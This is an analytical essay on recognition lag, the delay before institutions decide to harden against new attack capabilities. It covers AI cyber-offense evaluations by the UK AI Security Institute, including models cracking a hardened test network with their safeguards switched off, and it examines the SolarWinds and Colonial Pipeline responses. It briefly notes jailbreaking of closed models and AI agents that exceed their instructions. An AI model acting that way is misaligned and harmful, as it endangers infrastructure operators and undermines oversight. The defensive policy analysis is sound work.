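# Recognition lag: the delay between a new attack capability and the decision to harden against it

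## What is recognition lag, and why does it count as part of hardening time?

Recognition lag is the time between when an attack capability exists, or could be discovered, and when the institution responsible for defence accepts that it must act. The capability may be a new way into computer networks, a cheaper way to obtain a dangerous pathogen, or any other means of harm that attackers did not have before. Hardening means changes that make an attack less likely to succeed, or less damaging if it does, such as software patches, separated networks, tested backups, and stocks of vaccines and protective equipment.

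Engineers can often say how long a defence takes to build, but building starts only after somebody with the authority to order it believes in the threat. A water company that spends two years doubting that anyone would attack its remote-access system, then six months replacing it, takes two and a half years to harden, and the old system is exposed to attackers throughout.

### The stages and their origin

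Five events lie between a new capability and a working defence. The capability comes into existence. Experts learn of it. The responsible institution accepts that it must act, and then commits itself through something binding, such as a rule, an order or a budget. Finally the measure works in practice, which is a stricter test than its existence on paper. Recognition lag (R) covers everything up to the institution's acceptance. Decision lag (D) runs from acceptance to the binding commitment, and implementation lag (I) from the commitment to a defence that works. Their sum is the effective hardening time:

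H = R + D + I

R contains two different delays. During the first, experts don't yet know of a capability, and testing can fix that. During the second, experts know, but they cannot order hardening, and the people who can may not believe them. Publishing a working attack ends the first delay but may do nothing to shorten the second. Acceptance is also the hardest of the five events to date, because people in an institution accept a claim at different times, and an analyst may have written the right memo years before the head of the institution read it. The best evidence is usually the first official document that states a need to act.

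The division into lags comes from economics. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman (1948) wanted taxes and transfer payments to steady the economy automatically, with tax receipts falling and unemployment payments rising in a slump. He expected deliberate intervention to arrive later than these automatic responses, and to explain why, he split the total delay into three parts: the time from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes this list, and economists were still arguing in these terms then.

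Friedman noted that an automatic response has no recognition lag. The lag for deliberate action could even be negative if forecasters saw a downturn coming and the government acted before it arrived. He dismissed this possibility because of the forecasters' record, and thought it better to evaluate the present situation promptly than to rely on predictions.

He also suspected that policies with a short lag at one stage tend to have a long lag at another. The authorities can buy or sell securities promptly, but the effects probably take longest to appear, whereas public spending starts slowly and then changes employment almost at once. He admitted that much of this was conjecture. For hardening, it is a reason to consider the total delay before praising a quick decision, because an agency can publish an advisory overnight and then wait years for thousands of operators to follow it.

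The analogy with economic policy fails in one respect. Friedman worried that a late stimulus would arrive during a recovery and make the cycle worse. A late patch seldom makes matters worse, and it still stops some later attackers although it comes too late to stop the early ones.

### The time available

Whether H is too long depends on how long attackers have to wait for the capability. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, published in 2025 by Helen Toner, offers a way to think about that wait for AI. Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, was arguing against plans to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She points out that training the best model in the world costs more each year, while reproducing any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Often, a task that needs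 a world-class computing cluster can be done on a laptop with a gaming chip only a couple of years later. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of performance, so it will start out expensive and available to few people, then become cheaper and more widely available.

Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's appearance in frontier models, the most advanced of their day, and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She starts the buffer when people can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it. She judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because the forecast was already clear. As evidence, she cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving such help.

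With B for the length of the buffer, defenders are in time only if

H ≤ B

When H is larger than B, H − B is the period in which attackers have the tool and the defence is not ready. Both quantities have to be measured from the same day, but the choice of day does not affect the comparison, because starting a year earlier adds a year to each. The outcome depends on whether the defence works before the capability spreads. The choice of day does change R, and therefore any judgement of how slow the institution was.

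Toner's scheme depends on forecasting, which Friedman distrusted. With a good forecast, an institution can accept the threat before the capability exists, and the recognition lag, R, falls to zero or below. Without one, the buffer opens late. Toner also saw other ways the scheme could fail. Several threats might arrive together, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she added that attackers move faster than defenders even where AI favours defence in the long run. A teenager in a basement can use a newly released model long before thousands of infrastructure operators have worked through their old code. She described the result as a dangerous but temporary transition period, which is why delays of months matter.

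In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) discuss what defenders should do with the buffer. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, without trying to change the capability or its spread. They describe a cycle of three steps: identify, forecast and assess the risks; identify and assess possible responses; implement the suitable ones and measure whether they work. The measurements then inform the next assessment of risk. They define a society's resilience as its capacity to keep this cycle going.

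The cycle maps only roughly onto R, D and I. Assessing risks belongs mostly to recognition, but Bernardi and colleagues list "shared awareness and understanding" among the conditions for implementation, beside institutional capacity and international coordination. Their example is smoking, where society took decades to bring in measures after people widely understood the harm. The assessment was complete, but the government departments, firms and voters who had to act on it either had not yet taken it in or could not agree. Looking only at what experts knew would miss this delay. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which DARPA and ARPA-H, two American research agencies, paid for work on hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws.

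Identifying the end of the cycle needs as much care as identifying its beginning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience against AI harms as "uneven and largely untested". Until a measure has been tested, nobody knows whether its implementation lag is over.

### A buffer of four to seven months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured one part of the buffer directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares closed models, which users reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. A reasonable date for when a capability becomes widely available is therefore the day an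 open-weight model matches an earlier closed one.

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. One set of 70 short tasks tested particular skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. In the other tests, models had to attack simulated networks from first access onwards. On a 32-step corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

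If B is four to seven months and both clocks start at the release of the closed model, an institution that needs three months to accept the threat has one to four months left to decide and build. If it needs five months, a four-month buffer runs out before it has decided anything. Suppose deciding and building together take six months, which would be quick for a large organisation. The gaps of 2025 would then allow a recognition lag of up to four months, if the buffer was at the long end. The gaps of 2026 would allow one month at most. At the short end of the 2026 range, the institution would have to start two months before the closed model comes out, based on a forecast.

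A lag of a few months is realistic. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to find software flaws, in early April 2026. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action in the week of 26 June. That was about eleven weeks later, or between a third and two thirds of the buffer. This measurement is rough. Some officials had recognized the threat much earlier, since AISI published its own test of Mythos Preview in April. But the call to action is not binding, and every power company that reads it has its own recognition lag. Implementation has not caught up in the meantime. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the new models have sped up the discovery of flaws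 but not their repair.

Other measurements are close to the figure of four to seven months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, put the gap on offensive cyber tasks at about 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, a result Mantell and Stewart (2026) included in their October round-up in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap is shorter on general ability, where Epoch AI, the research organisation behind Barry's analysis, puts it at four months on average since January 2026.

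The gap also depends on the task. AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. V4-Pro trailed by five months on AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated corporate network it did worse than a closed model seven months older. AISI warned that its July figure covers only cyber capabilities and is not a forecast of how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

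People can jailbreak or steal a closed model and misuse it, so the real buffer may be shorter than the gap between closed and open releases. Attackers also need some time to turn a released model into an operation, which lengthens the buffer. Nobody seems to have measured either effect well enough to correct the estimate, so half a year is a fair working value for cyber attacks until somebody does.

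### When the clock starts

It is debatable when a recognition lag starts, because a capability rarely arrives on one day. An attack may be a theory before anyone demonstrates it, and experts may warn of it before or after the demonstration. The history of AI systems that find software flaws is fairly well documented, and the length of the lag differs depending on which of these events counts as the start.

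By 2024, Bernardi and colleagues had described AI that helps small groups find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, though they made no claim about how likely this was. The first demonstration came that year, when Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, reported the first such flaw discovered by an AI model, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Through most of 2025, reported finds stayed in single or double digits. Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in early 2026, and Anthropic then claimed that Mythos had found thousands. If the Five Eyes statement of June 2026 marks acceptance, recognition took roughly two years from the first find, about four months from Opus 4.6, and eleven weeks from Mythos Preview.

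*The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contains a case for an early start date. The Forum notes that in early 2025 researchers extrapolated scores on a programming benchmark and predicted 87% for early 2026. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. On this reading, Mythos was close to trend, and institutions could have seen it coming a year ahead. AISI counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed, which favours a start date of April 2026. The two positions are partly compatible, because a code-repair benchmark can show that models are improving but gives little indication of the month in which one will first complete an intrusion.

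Even specialists have a poor record with forecasts of that second sort. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke it in all 12 attempts. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. If the institute that designs the tests can be this wrong, it is harsh to count an ordinary regulator's delay from the day a trend line first pointed to the new capability.

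Each choice of start date also makes someone look better. Counting from the first theory makes every institution look negligent, because in hindsight people remember the one speculative paper that came true and forget the many that did not. Counting from the first demonstration requires deciding how realistic the demonstration had to be. The date of the first expert warning depends on who counts as an expert and whether the warning reached the people with the power to act. An average of the three would hide these problems. It is better to report a separate lag from each start date and to name the event that ends it. This applies as much to cases such as the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021 as it does to AI.

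### Demonstrations, near misses and warning shots

Three terms for the events that might end a recognition lag are easy to confuse, and Bernardi and colleagues' causal chain of harm from AI helps separate them. Its stages are the development of a capability, its diffusion to users, a harmful use, an initial harm and a wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's systems, and sells what he finds there to a hostile state.

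A capability demonstration is public or official proof that an attack is possible, made before the attack harms anyone. On the chain, it belongs to development or diffusion. A recent example is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Such demonstrations leave room for doubt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: no human security team was watching the network, one of Windows' stronger protections was off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but in a post accompanying it he told organisations to reassess their resilience. His agency therefore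 had no recognition lag, counted from this demonstration.

In a near miss, someone uses the capability or a system fails, and serious harm is avoided only by luck. Suppose the criminal gets into the arms manufacturer's network but happens to copy the catering contracts rather than anything dangerous. If the company's monitoring had thrown him out, that would have been a successful defence, and the lesson would be to keep doing the same thing. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards, and a victim has an incentive to credit its monitoring.

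A warning shot is an event that causes limited harm, short of catastrophe, and could lead institutions to act against a larger threat of the same kind. An event that everyone ignored still counts, because the term describes an opportunity to learn. Some events from late 2026 may qualify. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, and Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack took some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions down for days. Whether these are warning shots depends on which larger threats count as the same kind. An interruption to benefit payments is plainly a warning of longer interruptions. It is less obviously a warning of an attack on the power grid, and much less obviously one of an engineered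 pathogen.

These candidates concern misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is a separate problem, even when the damage looks similar, because the defences that stop a hostile person may not restrain an agent.

An institution that acts on a demonstration of a new attack capability may still have most of the buffer left. If it waits for a warning shot, its decision lag begins only after at least one attacker has acquired and used the capability, and the remaining buffer is the time until other attackers do the same.

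## What was known before the SolarWinds attack, and what changed after it?

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker breaks into a software maker that the victims trust and hides malicious code in a product before it ships. Customers then install the code themselves, usually with a routine update. One break-in can give the attacker access to thousands of networks, and customers who follow the standard advice to install updates promptly are exposed first.

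In the best-known case, the software maker was SolarWinds, a Texan company. Its Orion product monitors network activity and manages connected devices, so whoever controls it can see and change a great deal. Federal agencies used Orion widely.

### The attack and its discovery

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has given two dates for the first break-in. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) dates it to September 2019, and *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) dates it to January 2019, based on a statement by SolarWinds' chief executive. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

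The intruders first tested their method by placing test code in Orion. In February 2020 they added a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an outsider remote access, to an Orion file. SolarWinds unknowingly distributed the backdoor in several Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June 2020. After installation the backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks to avoid detection. It then gathered information about the system and, on some networks, contacted servers that the intruders controlled. The intruders used what it sent back to choose which victims to pursue, and sent them more malware.

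SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update and that the intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them. A National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. The chairwoman of a House committee gave a higher total of nine agencies and over 100 private companies, according to The Record's *Cybersecurity Failings Get Top Billing Among Lawmakers and Federal Watchdogs*. Her count and SolarWinds' may cover different victims, since the intruders used other techniques besides the backdoor in the update.

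In November 2020 FireEye, a cybersecurity company, detected an intruder in its own systems and later told SolarWinds that someone had tampered with the Orion software. The public learned of the campaign in December. Microsoft told several federal agencies that the intruders had breached their unclassified systems.

The purpose of the attack was espionage and the harm was mostly stolen information, but GAO noted that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. SolarWinds therefore fits the definition of a warning shot.

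### What the government already knew

The intruders went undetected for 22 months if they arrived in January 2019, or 14 if they arrived in September. In either case, about eight of those months came after the first tainted update went out. These figures measure how well one group of spies hid and how poorly their victims watched for them. The recognition lag is separate, because officials can know that a kind of attack exists without having noticed the latest example.

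By 2020 there had been several public examples of attacks through tampered software. In June 2017 attackers spread NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware, through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and it disabled companies around the world. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military early the next year. In September 2017 researchers found that someone had tampered with CCleaner, a popular program for cleaning up computers. More than two million people had downloaded the altered version, and the attackers had then sent further malware to a few dozen machines at technology companies. In March 2019 the security firm Kaspersky disclosed that attackers had corrupted an update tool from the computer maker ASUS to reach about 600 particular machines. The method the intruders used with Orion, infecting many machines to reach a few, was therefore known three years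 before FireEye found them.

Official warnings go back to at least March 2012, when GAO reported on the supply chains of national-security agencies. It reported on foreign-made telecommunications equipment in 2013, on the State Department's suppliers in 2017, and on supply-chain risks to federal agencies twice in 2018. "We've warned about it before," Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, told a House committee in early 2021.

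Much of this earlier concern was about counterfeit parts and foreign suppliers. GAO's examples of supply-chain harm include counterfeit batteries that explode and counterfeit cables that melt, and two of its earlier reports dealt with foreign manufacturers or hostile states. Congress and the executive had acted on that concern before 2020. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain*, a briefing by an American law firm, mentions Section 889, a 2018 provision that stops agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and certain other Chinese companies. Such a rule depends on who made the product. Orion would have passed, because its maker was American and the updates came from the maker. An official could have taken supply-chain risk seriously in 2018 and still had no defence against a tampered update from a trusted supplier.

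The length of the recognition lag therefore depends on how broadly one defines the threat. When FireEye discovered the attack, the government had been hearing warnings about supply-chain risk in general for almost nine years, and it had had a major example of a tampered update for about three and a half. The lag for foreign equipment was shorter than either of these, because a binding rule already existed.

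When an agency won't act until it sees an attack, the time it takes somebody to notice the attack adds to the recognition lag, and spies try to prolong that time. If FireEye had missed the intruder, the government's acceptance would have been delayed until somebody discovered the attack.

### The audit of 23 agencies

GAO had been checking whether federal agencies managed supply-chain risks in information technology. It published the results in December 2020, the month the attack became public. *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2021) repeats the finding that none of the 23 civilian agencies had fully implemented a selected set of foundational practices for managing these risks. GAO made 145 recommendations to the agencies.

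By May 2021, five months into the SolarWinds cleanup, six of the 23 agencies had sent GAO updates on their progress. The attack had made the subject urgent across the government, but no agency had fully carried out the basic measures GAO had already recommended.

These agencies already had information about the practices, but GAO can only recommend changes, not order them. The same is true of its cybersecurity advice as a whole. When Dodaro testified, agencies had yet to act on about 750 of the 3,300 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010. In November 2021 the figure was about 900 of 3,700, so the share not acted on stayed close to a quarter through the year after the attack.

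The practices might not have stopped the Russians. Dodaro said it was impossible to know whether they would have, but that following his agency's advice "certainly would have led to an earlier discovery". Earlier discovery is plausible but not certain. Dodaro was defending his own recommendations, and the victims included FireEye, a company that specializes in finding intruders.

Dodaro also complained that the White House had abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator in May 2018. John Bolton, then national security adviser, had called the post a layer of bureaucracy. Congress created a similar post by law in January 2021, after the attack, but it was still vacant when Dodaro testified. So, soon after NotPetya, the government had removed part of its means of recognising such threats.

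### From the emergency to the executive order

The first response was quick. On 13 December 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, issued an emergency directive telling agencies how to prevent further exploitation. On 16 December the National Security Council activated a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, in which CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence worked together with support from the National Security Agency. A 2016 presidential directive had already set out who could call such a group and what it would do.

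The group gathered intelligence and published guidance and tools for finding the intruders. Agencies later told GAO that sharing information had often been slow and difficult, and that some of them had preserved too little data to investigate properly. GAO also warned that the intruders might have kept access that nobody had found. All this work was aimed at removing these intruders, and it left other software makers as open to tampering as SolarWinds had been.

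Hardening against the next attack began on 12 May 2021, 150 days after the emergency directive, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021). The order has 115 provisions, and all actions with deadlines were due by May 2022. Agencies had to adopt encryption and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They had to plan for "zero trust" networks, which check each user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside. They also had to install software that monitors individual computers for signs of intrusion. Other provisions covered sharing threat information, a standard playbook for incidents, and a board to review major attacks.

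Section 4 of the order dealt with the software supply chain. NIST, the federal standards institute, described the problem as a lack of transparency, too little attention to resisting attack, and inadequate controls against tampering. Biden's remedy relied on the government's buying power. NIST would define good practice for developing software, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, would tell agencies to apply it to what they bought. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the wider aim as moving responsibility for security from individual companies towards the firms that supply their software and services.

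### SolarWinds or Colonial Pipeline?

The order's contents suggest that it was a response to SolarWinds, although Biden signed it five days after a cyberattack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Software supply chains account for 17 of the 55 requirements that GAO later examined, more than any other subject. Biden told the new review board to start with the events of December 2020. The 55 requirements apply to federal agencies and, through purchasing, to their suppliers, but none binds a pipeline operator. Officials are also unlikely to have written the order's 115 provisions in five days.

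Lawyers at Akin Gump, citing the White House's fact sheet, called the executive order a direct response to incidents such as SolarWinds and the product of years of concern about supply chains. According to GAO's *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024), malicious campaigns including SolarWinds prompted the order "in part". It may also have been a response to Microsoft's disclosure in March 2021 that attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in its Exchange email servers, which put about 400,000 customers at risk.

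The Colonial Pipeline shutdown may have hastened the signing of the order or drawn more attention to it, but it cannot have shaped much of the text. Its main influence was on the pipeline rules and the 2022 incident-reporting law. Dating acceptance from the shutdown gives a decision lag of five days, which makes the government look thirty times faster than it was.

### What 49 completed requirements are worth

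In its 2024 report, GAO narrowed the 115 provisions to 55 leadership and oversight requirements, which are actions to assist or direct other agencies in carrying out the order. CISA, NIST and OMB had to perform them. As of March 2024, they had completed 49 and partly completed five. The remaining requirement did not apply because it concerned agencies that asked to deviate from the incident playbook, and none had asked.

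That high score is weak evidence that the government became harder to break into, because most of the completed items are documents. All eight requirements in the section on modernising federal cybersecurity are complete. Four consist mainly of receiving plans, reports or explanations from agencies, and the other four of producing guidance and frameworks. One required CISA to receive a written rationale from each agency that could not fully adopt multifactor authentication and encryption in time, so an agency could help meet that requirement without having these protections fully in place.

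GAO's count shows whether three lead agencies had done what the president told them to do. It is some evidence of progress, because guidance has to be written before anyone can follow it. But the 55 provisions it covers leave out those that each agency had to carry out on its own systems, where hardening happens.

Three of the five unfinished requirements concern money. OMB could not show that it had worked out the costs of sharing threat information, or that it had coordinated with agencies on the resources they needed to monitor computers and keep logs. Logs matter here because missing data had hampered the SolarWinds investigation.

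The fourth item concerned critical software, which the order defines as software that performs functions critical to trust, such as programs with high privileges or direct access to a network. A product like Orion fits that description well. NIST published the definition, but CISA never issued the list of software categories that would have shown agencies which kinds of software to look for. CISA worried about the quality of its data and how agencies and industry would interpret the list. It missed its own September 2023 target and set no new one. The fifth item was to improve the review board's operations.

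GAO lists all five resulting recommendations as open. It closes a recommendation only after confirming what the agency has done, so there may be some progress it has not yet confirmed.

Better evidence would be the share of systems that actually have the protections, or the results of tests in which hired attackers try to get in. Incident counts can't replace these measures. Agencies reported an average of about 31,500 incidents a year from fiscal 2017 to 2022 and 30,659 in fiscal 2022, which is almost no change. But those counts include lost laptops and improper use as well as espionage, and better monitoring would raise them.

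### What the orders of 2025 and 2026 kept and withdrew

The order came closest to changing companies like SolarWinds through the attestation, a signed statement in which a software maker declares that it follows secure development practices. OMB instructed agencies on the practices in September 2022, sixteen months after the order. CISA and OMB issued the attestation form in March 2024, 39 months after the attack became public.

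The form probably would not have stopped the attack, because it records what the software maker believes, and SolarWinds believed its updates were clean. The practices behind the form are still relevant. NIST advised companies to separate their software development environments and to give buyers a way to verify a product's integrity, and the Russians had succeeded by altering Orion inside SolarWinds.

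On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144. Its section on software began by stating that insecure software remained a challenge for providers and users (Federal Register, 2025). The order would also have added the collection of attestations to the federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), another law firm's briefing. Much of the work the order called for never began.

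President Trump amended Executive Order 14144 on 6 June 2025 with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). He deleted the first two subsections of the software section, which removed the plan for the purchasing rules. CRS stresses that he did not revoke the earlier cybersecurity orders, so Order 14028 stayed in place. He also kept the work on standards. NIST was to form a consortium with industry on secure development by August 2025, write guidance on deploying patches safely by September, and publish a preliminary update of its voluntary Secure Software Development Framework by December.

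OMB's 2022 instructions stayed in force for seven months after this change. On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded them, along with a companion memorandum. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set their own assurance policies. They may still use the attestation form and may require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, but no government-wide rule now requires them to do either. The common requirement had lasted 22 months from the publication of the form.

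OMB's director, Russell Vought, gave two reasons. The old policy had neglected insecure hardware, which is a fair point about rules concerned with software. He also called the process unproven and burdensome, and said that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, an industry body for software security, disagreed about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. His main complaint was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. He wrote that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the full framework anyway. That may be true of SAFECode's members, but the form was most useful for companies without such a programme, and it would have been a real burden for them.

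Vought was right that nobody had proved the attestations worked, but he offered no proof for his alternative, which lets each agency judge its own risks. The best available evidence on how agencies use that freedom is the 2020 audit, which found that none of the 23 agencies audited had fully put the basic practices in place. Agencies may do better now, after five more years of guidance, but CRS says the proposed fiscal 2026 budget would largely reduce cybersecurity allocations.

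### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The order also called for a Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and private companies, to learn from major attacks. It was meant to work somewhat like air-accident investigators, finding causes and publishing recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, set up the board in February 2022.

Biden had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds campaign, but it began with Log4j, a flaw discovered in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. GAO nevertheless marked the SolarWinds review as complete because the federal government had reviewed the incident and the board's Log4j report included some information about it. For the government's review, GAO cites its own 2022 report. The board later examined the extortion group Lapsus$ and an intrusion by Chinese hackers into senior officials' email.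 In April 2024, nearly three years after the order, it blamed the intrusion on avoidable errors by Microsoft. A supplier had again failed, although the hackers did not tamper with a product as the Russians had.

In January 2025 the new Trump administration removed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. An official memo said this was to eliminate the misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies, as The Record reported in *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The dismissals ended that investigation, and Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board was still empty in November 2026.

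Reviving the old board would not fix its weaknesses. It could not compel testimony, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it a case. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that nothing guarded against conflicts of interest among its members. Two bills introduced in the autumn of 2026 would create a successor, one of them with subpoena power, but both will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027. Until a successor exists, a company or agency that suffers a serious incident largely investigates itself, and other institutions learn only what it chooses to publish.

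### The lags, with dates

In the table below, recognition ends with CISA's directive of 13 December 2020. The directive addressed one intruder, so one could argue that the government accepted the wider threat only when Biden signed the order. This would move five months from the decision lag to the recognition lag without changing the total. The sum H excludes the first two rows because they describe the detection of this attack. The last row has no end date because nobody has measured whether the new practices made tampering harder.

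| Lag | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, from the break-in | January or September 2019 | November 2020, FireEye detects an intruder | 22 or 14 months |
| Detection, from the first tainted update | Late March 2020 | November 2020 | About 8 months |
| Recognition, supply-chain risk in general | March 2012, GAO's first listed warning | 13 December 2020, emergency directive | 8 years 9 months |
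| Recognition, tampered software updates | June 2017, NotPetya | 13 December 2020 | About 3½ years |
| Decision | 13 December 2020 | 12 May 2021, Executive Order 14028 | 5 months |
| Implementation, to OMB's instructions | 12 May 2021 | 14 September 2022 | 16 months |
| Implementation, to the attestation form | 12 May 2021 | March 2024 | 34 months |
| Implementation, to defences that work in practice | 12 May 2021 | Not established; OMB made the form optional on 23 January 2026 | Unknown |

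## What was known before the Colonial Pipeline attack, and what changed after it?

The Colonial Pipeline Company carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New Jersey, and estimates that it supplies about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. In May 2021 criminals locked computers on its business network and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for five days, and filling stations across the south-east ran dry. Twenty days after the attack, the federal government gave pipeline operators their first binding cybersecurity orders, although Congress had provided for such rules almost fourteen years earlier.

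### Voluntary guidelines

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made it responsible for security in all modes of transport, including pipelines. The law let TSA issue whatever regulations its work required. In August 2007 a second law required the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, to send pipeline operators security recommendations, and to issue and enforce regulations if the department judged them appropriate.

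TSA sent the recommendations but issued no regulations. It published voluntary Pipeline Security Guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018 and April 2021. It also asked operators of the 100 most critical pipeline systems, which it selected by the volume they carry, to accept voluntary reviews of company policies and particular sites. TSA officials said no operator had ever declined a review, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018).

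In 2008 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved mandatory cybersecurity standards for the companies that run the high-voltage electricity grid. The government had therefore accepted that hackers might attack energy infrastructure, and that voluntary measures were not enough for part of it. As power stations burned more gas, the grid came to depend more on pipelines, which had no such standards.

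There was a case against new security rules for pipelines. GAO described the industry as resilient, with parallel lines and a record of restoring service quickly after hurricanes or careless digging. The Natural Gas Council, an industry group, argued in December 2018 that the existing guidelines let companies keep ahead of new threats by setting goals and leaving the methods to each company, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls for reforms in TSA’s pipeline security program* (2018). This is a reasonable argument for flexible rules but a weaker one for voluntary rules, because companies are free to ignore voluntary goals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022), people in the industry had long questioned TSA's reliance on voluntary compliance.

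### The warnings

In 2007, the same year Congress passed the pipeline law, the government had proof that hackers could damage energy equipment. Researchers working with the Department of Homeland Security demonstrated this in an experiment by sending commands that made a diesel generator destroy itself without its operators knowing.

From December 2011, an attacker whom officials could not identify broke into a series of American gas pipeline companies, and a federal response team reported the intrusions in April 2012. In 2015, attackers entered the business networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies, moved from there into the systems that control physical equipment, and cut power to about 225,000 customers. In March 2018, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security reported that Russian attackers had entered energy companies' networks and collected information about their control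 systems. American intelligence agencies wrote in their January 2019 threat assessment that China could disrupt a gas pipeline for days or weeks.

These warnings concerned hostile states, but the attackers at Colonial were criminals after money. The evidence about criminals was newer but quite specific. In December 2019, ransomware called EKANS infected industrial control devices, reportedly in the United States, Europe and Japan. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files, and the attackers offer to sell the key. In February 2020, CISA reported that ransomware had reached the control network of an American gas compression facility, which its operator then shut down for about two days. In October 2020, the Department of Homeland Security predicted that criminals would increasingly use ransomware against critical infrastructure.

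So the government had a close precedent about fifteen months before the Colonial attack. It was smaller, because an attack on one compression facility cannot leave petrol stations in several states without fuel.

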